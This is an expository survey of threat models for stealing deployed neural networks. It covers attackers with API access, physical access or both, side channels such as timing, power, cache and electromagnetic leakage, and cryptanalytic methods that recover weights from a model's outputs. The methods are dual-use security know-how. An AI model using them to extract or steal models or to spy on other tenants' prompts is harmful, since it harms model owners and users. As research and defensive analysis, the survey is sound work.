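# Attackers with API access, physical access, or both: threat models for a deployed AI model

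## What a deployed model holds and how a threat model is written

A deployed model is a trained machine-learning system that takes inputs from people or programs and returns answers. Its owner usually keeps its internals secret, but outsiders have two routes to them. One is the application programming interface (API), which carries inputs in and answers out. The other is the hardware. Every calculation takes time, draws power and gives off electromagnetic radiation, and a person close enough to the machine can measure these effects or disturb the calculation itself. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) calls this a twofold attack surface and contrasts it with that of cryptographic modules, whose designers build the mathematics to withstand attack.

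Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that neural networks have no such protection by design, because their makers aim for accuracy. Yet owners have good reasons to keep a network's internals secret. A strong network is a trade secret, and its owner has paid for training data, many trial runs to find good settings, and the final training run. Secrecy also helps prevent evasion, since anyone who has the internals of a spam filter can easily work out messages that get past it.

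*Model extraction* means learning a model's architecture, weights or behaviour well enough to copy all or part of it. The attacker's imitation is a *surrogate model*, and the original is the *target*.

### From pixels to an answer

Take a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers. These feed 128 units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every pixel by a weight of its own, sums the products, adds one further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function φ:

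o = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Ten output units then use their own weights and biases to combine the 128 results into ten raw scores, called *logits*, one for each digit.

The *architecture* of this network is the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the choice of φ. Engineers write it as 784-128-10. The *parameters* are the numbers that training fills in, here 101,632 weights and 138 biases. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same architecture end with different parameters. Carlini and his co-authors used a similar network as one of their test targets, a 784-128-1 network with a single output and 100,480 weights.

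The softmax function turns the logits z₁ … z₁₀ into probabilities that sum to one, using pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Suppose a smudged 3 produces a logit of 5 for "3", 3 for "8" and 0 for the other eight digits. Softmax gives about 84 per cent to "3", 11 per cent to "8" and just over half a per cent to each of the rest. The network's answer is the digit with the highest score.

The owner decides how much of this the user sees. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of output: the label alone ("3"), the label with its score, the few highest scores, all the scores, and the raw logits. The first is *label-only output*, which cryptographers call the hard-label setting. Logits carry slightly more information than probabilities, because adding the same number to all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.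 Some services also return an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the answer. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a further kind of output.

Joud and colleagues distinguish the network as an abstract function from its physical implementations. One network may have many implementations, for example on a 32-bit microcontroller, a desktop processor, or a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. The weights can differ between implementations. To fit a network on a small device, engineers often round its weights to short integers, a step called quantization, which slightly changes the function the network computes. Someone who copies the model from a device therefore gets that device's version, which may differ from the original.

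### What an attacker may want

Jagielski and colleagues divide attackers' motives into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants to use the model without paying to build it or paying for each query, so a working copy is enough. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy to use in a second attack, so its similarity to the target matters more than its quality.

That second attack usually has one of two aims. The first is to find *adversarial examples*, inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model answers wrongly. The second is to learn about the training data. In *membership inference*, the attacker tests whether a particular record was in the training set, which can reveal a diagnosis if the set contains only patients with one disease. In *data reconstruction*, the attacker recovers the content of training records.

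A copy of the model makes adversarial examples easier to find. An attacker who holds the copy's weights can calculate how each pixel raises or lowers each score, and can search for a small harmful change without paying query fees or being watched by the provider. The result often works on the target too. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes this transfer partly to the way different models trained for the same task learn intersecting decision boundaries, the borders in input space where the answer switches. A copy is helpful but not essential, since NIST also describes searches that use only queries, typically fewer than 1,000.

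The case is more mixed for training data. Carlini and colleagues cite work in which attackers with full access rebuilt identifiable faces from a face-recognition model and extracted from a language model the kind of sensitive text that can include credit card numbers. For membership inference, however, Joud and colleagues cite a formal result that the best possible attack needs only the model's loss on the record, which measures how little probability the model gave to the correct answer. An attacker who knows the correct answer can calculate the loss from a full list of scores, so knowing the weights would not improve the attack. A copy should therefore help most where the interface returns only labels, and then only if it reproduces the target's confidence as well as its answers.

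### Three standards for a copy

*Task accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the right answer. *Fidelity* is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. For N test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, a target f and a surrogate g, Oliynyk and colleagues write them as two counts:

accuracy = (number of i with g(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

fidelity = (number of i with g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / N

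Accuracy and fidelity diverge whenever the target makes mistakes. Suppose the digit network misreads 50 of 1,000 test pictures. A surrogate that repeats all its answers, errors included, scores 95 per cent for accuracy and 100 per cent for fidelity. A surrogate that reads every picture correctly scores 100 per cent for accuracy and 95 per cent for fidelity. The thief would prefer the second surrogate, and the attacker on reconnaissance would prefer the first. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) illustrate this preference with three lines drawn through a field of dots in their essay *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’*.

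A fidelity figure depends heavily on the inputs used to measure it. When Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogates of a clothing classifier, agreement was 93.4 per cent on ordinary test pictures and 60.2 per cent on random noise. *Functional equivalence* avoids this dependence because it requires g(x) = f(x) on every possible input.

A still stricter goal is *exact extraction*, a copy with the same weights in the same places. Jagielski and colleagues treat it as a straw man because a model's answers alone can never determine its exact weights. In the digit network, which uses ReLU, doubling a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. The 128 hidden neurons can also be reordered in about 10²¹⁵ ways without changing the network's behavior. Queries can at best identify the family of equivalent networks to which the target belongs.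 This argument covers only an attacker who sees the inputs and outputs of a machine that runs correctly. *SNIFF* (2020), a study of attacks that induce hardware errors, states the limit with that qualification, "fault-free".

Computers also round their arithmetic, so perfect equality is too strict a test in practice. Carlini and colleagues therefore use a version with two tolerances. Models f and g are *(ε, δ)-functionally equivalent* on a set of inputs S if, for x drawn at random from S,

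Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Under this definition, if an input is drawn at random from S, the two outputs differ by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε limits the size of a discrepancy, and δ limits how often a larger one may occur. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, for instance, at most one input in a thousand may produce outputs more than a hundredth apart. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues, 2024) applies the same definition to an attack that uses hardware measurements, so the two lines of research share a common measure.

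The definition compares the models' numerical outputs, while fidelity compares their labels, but the two are related. If every logit of the copy lies within ε of the original's, the models can choose different digits only on near-ties, where the target's top two logits differ by at most 2ε.

No one can verify full equivalence by trying every input, because the digit network alone has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible input pictures at 256 shades per pixel. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers instead test samples or, in experiments where they own the target, compare the recovered weights with the true ones.

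### Where models run, and what the hardware exposes

Many models run as cloud services. Customers usually pay per query, and the API conceals the model's architecture and parameters, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Customers never see the machine. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) identifies insiders at hosting companies and members of the chip's design team as people who could get physical access to it.

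A model can also run on a customer's own servers, which gives the customer both query and physical access. On a phone, the owner holds the hardware, so the developer relies on obfuscation and tamper-proofing to keep the model from being extracted. Embedded devices, such as a medical sensor or a vehicle controller, run on anything from a small microcontroller to a large FPGA and may sit unattended where strangers can reach them.

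Three terms from hardware security recur in all these settings.

A *side channel* is an unintended signal, such as timing, power use or electromagnetic emission, that depends on what a machine is computing. According to NIST's glossary entry on side channels, an attacker can infer a secret from such signals while a program runs. A *trace* is one recording of the signal during one run of the model.

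*Fault injection* is deliberate interference with a running computation. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists voltage and clock glitches, laser light and electromagnetic pulses in its *Side-Channel Attack* entry in a catalogue of techniques against spacecraft. These can flip bits or make a processor skip a check. MITRE classes fault injection as an "active" side-channel attack, but most work on neural networks treats observation and interference as separate attacks.

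A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operating system. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry document, requires a TEE to provide some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes server designs in which the processor keeps the TEE's contents encrypted in main memory and decrypts them only inside the TEE, with keys that software outside it cannot read.

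### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a written description of the attacker that a system is supposed to withstand or that an experiment is supposed to imitate. It has four parts. The *goal* is what the attacker wants, such as a surrogate of a given fidelity. *Prior knowledge* is what the attacker has before starting, such as the architecture, some of the training data, or a public model the owner started from. *Access* is what the attacker can do to the target and see of it. The *budget* limits the attacker's effort. For an attack through the API, it is mostly a number of queries; for an attack with physical access, it should also include traces, equipment and hours alone with the device.

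Threat models can vary widely, as two published examples show. One is from Carlini and colleagues. The other is from Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, a study of power measurements on an FPGA.

| | Carlini and colleagues | Brosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Parameters that make the copy (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent | An identical clone of the network |
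| Prior knowledge | The architecture | Neither architecture nor parameters |
| Access | Any input; the complete numerical output at 64-bit precision; no side channel | Chosen inputs; power use or overall electromagnetic emission; no tampering, no reading of memory |
| Budget | Counted in queries and computation | No limit stated |

Many papers summarize all this in one word. In NIST's usage, a *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, a *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing and can only send queries, and a *gray-box* attacker is somewhere in between. Papers don't always follow these definitions. Carlini and colleagues call their setting black-box, although their attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, which NIST gives as an example of gray-box. Joud and colleagues also use black-box for an attacker who holds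 a probe over the chip, because they use the term for what the attacker knows at the outset, not for what the attacker can measure.

Vague threat models make results hard to compare. Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction defined a threat model explicitly, and some of those departed from it in their experiments. The reviewers had to infer most of the assumptions from the experimental set-ups. When they sorted the papers by what the attacker knows, no group contained more than 11 comparable attacks.

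The same study excludes side-channel attacks on the ground that their assumptions differ too much for a direct comparison. NIST's six attacker capabilities for predictive models include query access but not hardware measurement, and NIST assigns attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity. In side-channel research, Brosch and colleagues assume an attacker who chooses the inputs but does not use the network's outputs. These choices are reasonable for each study, but together they leave an attacker who reads the outputs while measuring power consumption outside much of the standard vocabulary.

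## The three adversaries and the cases between them

One early scheme does have room for that attacker. Duddu and Rao (2019), in *AIRAVATA*, wanted to estimate how much a neural network leaks under different extraction attacks, and they began by sorting attackers according to their access:

- *Adversary 1* can query the model through a remote API but cannot reach the hardware.
- *Adversary 2* has physical access to the hardware but no API to query.
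- *Adversary 3* has both.

The three adversaries have API access only, physical access only, or both. Duddu and Rao sort the published attacks into five groups and assign each adversary the ones its access permits. In the table, the activation function is the non-linear function φ that each neuron applies.

| Attack | Open to | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Timing a complete run | API-only, combined | Number of layers |
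| Training a classifier to guess a model's design from its inputs and outputs | API-only, combined | Number and type of layers, parameters per layer, activation function |
| Stealing functionality, by training a surrogate on the target's answers or solving equations | API-only, combined | Parameter values, settings used in training |
| Watching memory accesses and the cache | Physical-only, combined | Number and type of layers, parameters per layer, activation function |
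| Measuring power | Physical-only, combined | Number of layers, parameters per layer, parameter values, activation function |

In this scheme, an adversary with only physical access cannot steal the model's functionality, because it has no API answers to train a surrogate on. An adversary with both kinds of access may use all five attacks, but Duddu and Rao call this setting "hypothetical".

Two years later, Joud and colleagues made it their default for embedded devices. A single attacker works on both sides of their twofold attack surface, feeding inputs to the device, collecting either only a label or a full list of scores, and recording power use or electromagnetic emissions. They warn that using both sides together may make extraction easier.

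### How the three compare

The combined adversary can do whatever either of the others can, simply by leaving some access unused. Let V(S) be the best result an attacker can get from a set of attacks S, with the goal, budget and prior knowledge held fixed. Anyone who holds a larger set can still follow every plan that S allows, so adding attacks never lowers V. Hence

V(combined) ≥ max( V(API-only), V(physical-only) )

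The formula allows a tie, and in Duddu and Rao's estimates the best remote attack does as well as the best combined attack. The fixed budget also matters, because a burglar with a valid account and one hour beside the server may learn less than a customer who sends queries for a year.

API-only and physical-only adversaries cannot be ranked this way, because each has attacks the other lacks. Duddu and Rao's scheme supports either order. The API-only adversary ranks higher by number of attributes covered, because its attacks cover all six in the scheme, while the physical-only adversary cannot learn the training settings. But Duddu and Rao call the API-only adversary weak and the physical-only one stronger, because hardware measurements give finer and more accurate information about the attributes both can learn.

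The ranking also changes with the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to copy the model cannot check how faithful the copy is without seeing the model's outputs. A probe on the chip records everyone's inputs, while an attacker who sees only the answers to their own queries learns little about what other people entered.

### Four questions

"Physical-only" is a poor description of most physical attacks. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), an early side-channel study of networks on embedded hardware, the attacker measures the device without disturbing it, but also feeds the network random or chosen inputs to recover its architecture and weights.

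Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) reviewed extraction through physical side channels in *SoK* and found that all existing methods for recovering weights need the exact inputs. The attacker guesses a weight, works out what the chip would compute from that weight and a known input, and checks the guess against the traces. An attacker who can probe the chip but doesn't know the inputs therefore could not carry out any of these attacks.

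Four questions describe an attacker more exactly:

1. Can the attacker choose the inputs?
2. Can the attacker see the outputs?
3. Can the attacker measure the hardware while the model runs?
4. Can the attacker alter the hardware or its computation?

An attacker may or may not be able to choose inputs, see outputs, measure the device and alter it, which gives 16 combinations. The API-only label covers one of them. The physical-only and combined labels cover three each, since an attacker may measure, alter or do both. Another combination is an outsider with no access at all. The remaining eight have no label, and in each the attacker can choose inputs or see outputs, but not both. Examples are Brosch and colleagues' attacker, who chooses inputs for an FPGA and ignores the answers, and a passer-by who watches a number-plate barrier open for some cars and stay shut for others.

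The earlier ordering carries over: an attacker with every ability that another has, plus one more, is at least as strong.

A "yes" often needs a qualification. An attacker may know the inputs without choosing them, for instance by filming the scene in front of a security camera. The outputs an attacker sees can range from a label to the raw logits. Attackers differ in where they can take measurements. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) assumes an attacker who can read, change and replay any data that travels outside the chip, but excludes power and electromagnetic measurements. Attackers also differ in when they can make alterations. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) includes attackers in the supply chain, who can tamper with a chip's design or manufacture before any model runs on it.

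### A remote user who times replies

Anyone who can query a model can also time its replies. Duddu and Rao therefore count timing as a remote attack, while Horváth and colleagues list it with power consumption as a physical side channel.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, showed that someone with an ordinary account could learn about other customers' prompts by timing replies. A provider can store its intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same words, which makes the reply start sooner. In September and October 2024, the researchers tested 17 providers with prompts of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), taking 250 timings where reuse was possible and 250 where it was not. They detected reuse at eight providers. At seven of these, different customers shared the store, so a fast reply could reveal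 that another customer had recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Gu and colleagues also inferred from the timings that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose design was not public, is a decoder-only transformer, in which each token depends only on those before it. They saw it reuse its computation for the opening of a prompt when the ending changed, which only this design can do. After they reported their results, at least five providers made changes.

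*FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) considers an API that returns only a label. The service looks up a private fact about a person, such as a surgical procedure, and feeds it to the model without showing it to the user. Some chips save time by skipping multiplications by zero, and the number of zeros varies with the hidden fact, so the running time can reveal it. With sample data from the same population, the attack picked the right procedure out of ten in 61 per cent of cases on Intel processors and 70 per cent on an Nvidia A100. It did much worse on medical scans, at 25 per cent across 11 classes. The differences in running time were mostly 20,000 to 30,000 processor cycles, or about ten microseconds at 3 GHz. Internet delays often vary by more than that, so a distant attacker would probably have to average many repeated queries.

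Both attackers count as API-only because they need only the access an ordinary customer has. Even if the owner reduces the output to a label, the attackers can still measure the reply time.

An eavesdropper on the network has even less access. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes work by Carlini and Nasr in which an eavesdropper infers properties of a user's prompt or the model's response from the timing of network traffic. The eavesdropper doesn't need to query the model or go near the machine, and so doesn't match any of the three adversaries.

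### A tenant on the same machine

Duddu and Rao list cache attacks under physical access, although they describe these attacks as exploiting resources that running programs share. Cloud companies often run programs for several customers on one server, so a customer can observe these shared resources without physical access to the machine.

In *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018), the shared resource is the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. Cache activity reveals how many matrix multiplications a network performs and how large the matrices are. For VGG, an image classifier, this reduced the possible architectures from more than 10³⁵ to 16, but it did not reveal the weights.

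Stronger separation between customers has not ended the problem. Nvidia's GH200 joins a processor to a graphics processing unit (GPU) and can split the GPU into partitions for different customers. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that all partitions share the counters that track memory use and the driver software that responds to them. Without administrator rights, their program distinguished between language models running in another partition with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. It also estimated the number of tokens processed, with an average error of 4.6. Nvidia acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue, calling the leak coarse-grained.

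The tenant can also spy on a model from a different GPU. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), a program on another GPU inferred the length of the victim model's replies and whether it had refused a request, without sending it anything. On a varied workload, the rank correlation between estimated and true length was 0.71 to 0.80. The victim model relied partly on the server's main processor and memory, which both GPUs used.

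Papers do not yet use consistent terms for these attacks. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) counts a program on the same device as physical access. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, put cloud co-tenants and attackers with lasers into one class of "hardware attacker". Hadad and Guri (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, use "physical" for leakage that an unprivileged program observes on a user's own computer. In their tests, a local vision model took about 2.3 times as long on square pictures as on oblong ones, so running time alone distinguished the two shapes without error.

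It is better to define physical access as the ability to measure or alter the hardware, and to specify whether the attacker does so with software or with instruments. By this definition, a co-tenant has physical access through software, and one who also opens an account with the victim's service becomes a combined adversary while working remotely. The distinction between software and instruments matters to the owner because they require different defenses. A locked server room stops an attacker with a probe but not a co-tenant, who can be kept out by renting the whole server, though that doesn't stop a probe.

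### A receiver a metre away

An attacker with an antenna can measure a chip without touching it or running code on it. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) detected a GPU's leakage from one metre away, through glass. They call this attacker weaker than the usual one, who places a probe directly over the chip and sometimes removes its heatsink first.

This attacker has less access but needs a good deal of prior knowledge. Horvath and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the inputs and has already identified the architecture. They also assume that the target is a public model whose owner adapted it with LoRA, a method that changes only a small subset of the weights. For a wholly proprietary model, the attacker would have to recover every weight. In terms of the four questions, this attacker can measure but cannot alter, and knows the inputs without necessarily choosing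 them.

### An identical device to practise on

In all the side-channel attacks that Horváth and colleagues review, the attacker has access to a device identical to the target. The attacker can load this practice device with a network whose weights are known and learn how the signals relate to the calculation. The practice device doesn't change the four answers for the target itself, so it belongs under prior knowledge and budget in the threat model.

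How much a practice device helps depends on what the attacker wants to learn. *Leaky Nets* (2021) gives the example of a fitness tracker that classifies heart signals. An attacker who wants the model feeds the tracker crafted signals and records its emissions. If every tracker ships with the same network, this attacker can use one bought from a shop and doesn't need a victim's device. An attacker who wants a wearer's heart data can study a shop-bought tracker in the same way beforehand, but then has to measure the wearer's own tracker while it runs.

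Attackers can easily buy a consumer product, such as a fitness tracker or a gaming GPU, to practise on. Data-centre hardware is harder to get, since a chip that a company builds solely for its own servers may never be on sale.

### The owner and the insider

The owner of a device can usually do all four things, with no time limit and nobody watching. The device can still restrict inputs and outputs. For example, a tracker takes its inputs through a heart sensor, and its screen may show only "normal".

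A device owner can also be an organization with its own servers. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a product that runs Google's Gemini models on a customer's servers. The models run inside confidential virtual machines, a form of TEE, which Google Cloud says protect the weights while they are in use. The customer therefore has both API and physical access, and Google relies on the TEE to keep the weights secret.

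Chip makers do not promise to protect against every attacker with physical access. After university researchers read traffic on the memory bus of recent Intel server processors, Intel (2025) repeated that such physical attacks were outside the scope of its protections. AMD takes the same view, according to SecurityWeek.

Insiders at a data centre vary more than owners do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, catalogues ways to steal a model's weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts the number at 38. An administrator who may copy the weight file does not need queries or probes. A technician who services the machines but has no password better fits the physical-only adversary, at least at first. If the model is on public sale, the technician can get API access by buying an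 account.

To combine an account with a probe, the attacker must measure the machine that processes their own query, while it does so. Gu and colleagues note that an API may send a prompt to any of several servers. A large service also tends to process many users' requests together, which mixes their signals. A technician with both kinds of access may therefore be unable to match a trace to an input, a problem that the owner of a single device does not have.

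### Who holds which access

In Computer Architecture Today, the computer scientist Adnan Siraj Rakin calls physical side channels the dominant threat on embedded devices, and attacks through shared hardware a popular choice in clouds where customers run their own code. The table shows which other abilities typical actors have. "With an account" means that the actor can get the ability by becoming a customer of the service.

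| Deployment | Actor | Chooses inputs | Sees outputs | Measures hardware | Alters hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud API | Customer | Yes | Yes | Reply time only | No |
| Cloud API | Co-tenant on the server | With an account | With an account | By software | Rarely, by software |
| Cloud API | Data-centre technician | With an account | With an account | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's own servers | Staff who use the model | Yes | Yes | Reply time only | No |
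| Customer's own servers | Staff who run the machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phone or computer | Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phone or computer | Another program on it | Usually not | Usually not | By software | Rarely, by software |
| Embedded device | Owner or operator | Through its sensors | What the device shows | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded device | Stranger nearby | Sometimes | What the device visibly does | From a distance | No, unless left alone with it |

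Many people with both API and physical access didn't have to break in to get it. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who fits an electromagnetic probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal its model. If that employee also operates the machine, the job gives them access to the model's inputs and outputs.

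## What can be learned through the API alone

An attacker with only an account can try to copy the model in two ways. One is to collect the model's answers to many inputs and train a surrogate to give the same answers. This works on almost any model but produces an imitation. The other is to treat the answers as equations and solve them for the weights, which can produce a near-exact copy, but so far only of small networks.

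*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a surrogate can imitate the target well without sharing its weights. Many sets of weights can produce the same predictions on ordinary test images.

### Training a surrogate

Surrogate training closely resembles knowledge distillation, a standard technique for training a small "student" network on the outputs of a large "teacher", so AI companies often call the hostile version a distillation attack.

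Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, and sorted the 47 on image classifiers partly by the data the attacker starts with. If the target model recognises digits, the most useful data for the attacker is more pictures from the same source as the training set. Digits from another source are next, followed by unrelated pictures such as holiday photographs. Some attackers use no real pictures and generate their own inputs. The largest attacks allow a million queries or more. An attacker can also start from a public pre-trained model, an advantage that earlier researchers had overlooked.

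Besides accuracy and fidelity, these papers often report *transferability*, the share of adversarial examples made for the surrogate that also fool the target. Some papers report only transferability. Their results are weak evidence about theft, because a surrogate can score well on transferability and still be a poor replacement for the target.

More queries bring the surrogate closer to the target but may never make the two match exactly. Jagielski and colleagues argued that learning-based attacks are fundamentally limited in achieving functional equivalence, so researchers who wanted exact copies turned to algebraic methods.

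### Solving for the weights

The algebra is easy for simple models. Logistic regression, a basic two-way classifier, multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds a bias β, and turns the total into a probability p. Undoing the last step gives

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

Each query that returns a precise probability gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them.

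In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models on commercial prediction services by querying them. The targets were models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they copied two logistic regressions with 650 and 1,485 queries, the second in two and a half minutes. On BigML, they copied two decision trees with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies matched their targets on every input tested. BigML charged between 10 cents and $5 per 1,000 queries, so copying either tree would have cost at most about $20.

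Neural networks are harder because each layer's non-linear function breaks up the equations. With ReLU, though, the break is clean. Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 4)

If a network has one ReLU neuron with incoming weight 2, bias −4 and outgoing weight 3, its output is zero until the input x reaches 2, then rises with slope 6. The position of this kink in the graph gives the ratio of the bias to the incoming weight (−4/2), and the change in slope gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights (2 × 3).

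With many inputs, the kink becomes a flat surface in input space. When an input crosses it, the output's slope along each input direction changes in proportion to the neuron's incoming weight for that direction. Measuring these changes reveals the weights up to a common factor, which researchers call the neuron's *signature*. The factor's size doesn't matter, because a ReLU neuron can be rescaled without changing the network's outputs, but its sign does. For example, 3 · ReLU(2x − 4) and 3 · ReLU(−2x + 4) have a kink at the same place with the same change of slope, but they are active on opposite sides of it. An attacker must therefore also find out which side each neuron is active on.

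The attacker can then recover the deeper layers one at a time. Once they know the first layer, they can calculate the outputs it passes to the second, and the second layer's kinks form flat surfaces in the space of those outputs. A mistake in an early layer carries into every layer recovered after it.

Carlini and colleagues turned this into a practical attack in 2020, borrowing from the cryptanalysis of block ciphers, which also alternate linear and non-linear steps. They extracted the 784-128-1 digit network with about 3 million queries (2²¹·⁵) in under an hour. However, they had to find the signs by trying combinations, and the number of these doubles with every neuron in a layer.

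In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez and colleagues showed how to find the signs of a network's weights in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size. They reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million parameters, but they assumed that the attacker had already recovered the size of every weight. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues point out in *Navigating the Deep* (2025) that the 2020 method could not have supplied those sizes for the deeper layers. In 2024, Foerster and colleagues ran the existing methods on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. They recovered six neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth, after 36 hours on each of those layers.

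Liu and colleagues fixed several of the causes and ran the first complete attack on networks this deep. Their best-documented success is on a digit-recognition network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. The attack took about 300 million queries and an hour and three-quarters on a desktop processor, and recovered 99.68 per cent of the weights that can affect the output. That percentage overstates the attack's success, because about 93 per cent of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. The recovered weights reproduced the network's output, with a relative error of at most 0.00003, on only 75 per cent of the inputs considered. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

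Attacking a deeper network therefore takes many more queries. The 2020 target had about 15 times as many weights as this one, all but 128 of them in a single layer, yet the attack on it took about a hundredth as many queries.

### When the service returns only a label

All the neural-network attacks above need exact numerical outputs to measure slopes. The researchers who developed the attacks described label-only output as a defence.

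In 2024, Chen, Dong and colleagues showed in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that this defence was not absolute. Their attack recovered networks with up to 100,000 parameters in a few hours on one processor core. But most of those parameters were connections from the many inputs to a handful of neurons. The computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the method handles only networks with a single output.

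*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, EUROCRYPT 2025) presents a polynomial-time attack that needs only the model's output labels. The attacker locates the decision boundary by finding where the label changes. Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, this boundary is made of flat patches, and it bends where a neuron switches on or off. Each bend reveals part of that neuron's signature, and bends in different places fill in the rest. The attack infers the neuron's sign statistically, because after crossing the neuron's surface, the boundary tends to bend again sooner on the side where the neuron is active.

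In tests on an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, the method usually recovered weights to 18 or more bits of precision. The earlier label-only attack would have needed an estimated 2²⁵⁶ steps.

The experiment tested the attack's components without carrying out a complete theft. For each layer, the researchers assumed that the attacker had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly. They left out the time needed to sort bends by neuron, which would have taken weeks with their simple method. They also calculated the boundary's direction from the model itself, whereas a real attacker would have to find it by querying. Deep layers needed a million or more bends. With 3,072 inputs, two patches per bend and perhaps 20 queries per measurement, that comes to more than 100 billion queries. The method also did not cover the output layer. *Extracting Some Layers of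 Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Canales-Martínez and Santos, 2025) later filled that gap.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputes the claim that this attack takes only polynomial time. The attack can find a neuron only if some of the attacker's inputs switch it on and others switch it off. In 20-layer networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes, some neurons were almost always on, and the chance of finding an input that switched one off fell exponentially with depth. An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, but one that is always on still affects the next layer. Missing just one left an error there that extra data reduced only up to a point.

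Carlini and colleagues called always-on neurons rare, which may be true of their networks with four hidden layers. Ito and colleagues also show how to work around these neurons by recovering their combined effect from the next layer. The resulting copy gives the same outputs as the original as long as those neurons stay on.

| Attack | Output used | Hidden layers | Parameters | Reported cost | Help the attacker had beyond the architecture |
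|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Exact numbers | 1 of 128 neurons | About 100,000 | 3 million queries, under 1 hour | None |
| *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | Exact numbers | 8 of 256 | 1.2 million | Signs only | Size of every weight |
| Liu and colleagues | Exact numbers | 8 of 8 | About 6,800 | 300 million queries, 1¾ hours | None |
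| Carlini and colleagues, 2025 | Label | 3 of 256, 1 of 64 | 935,370 | About 24 hours on 256 cores, without sorting | Earlier layers; boundary directions |

### How far the method reaches

The attacker had help with all the large networks in the table. The most ambitious complete attack so far, by Liu and colleagues, succeeded on a network with 64 hidden neurons. Even the label-only target was a weak classifier, with 52 per cent accuracy on a ten-class task where the best models exceed 99 per cent.

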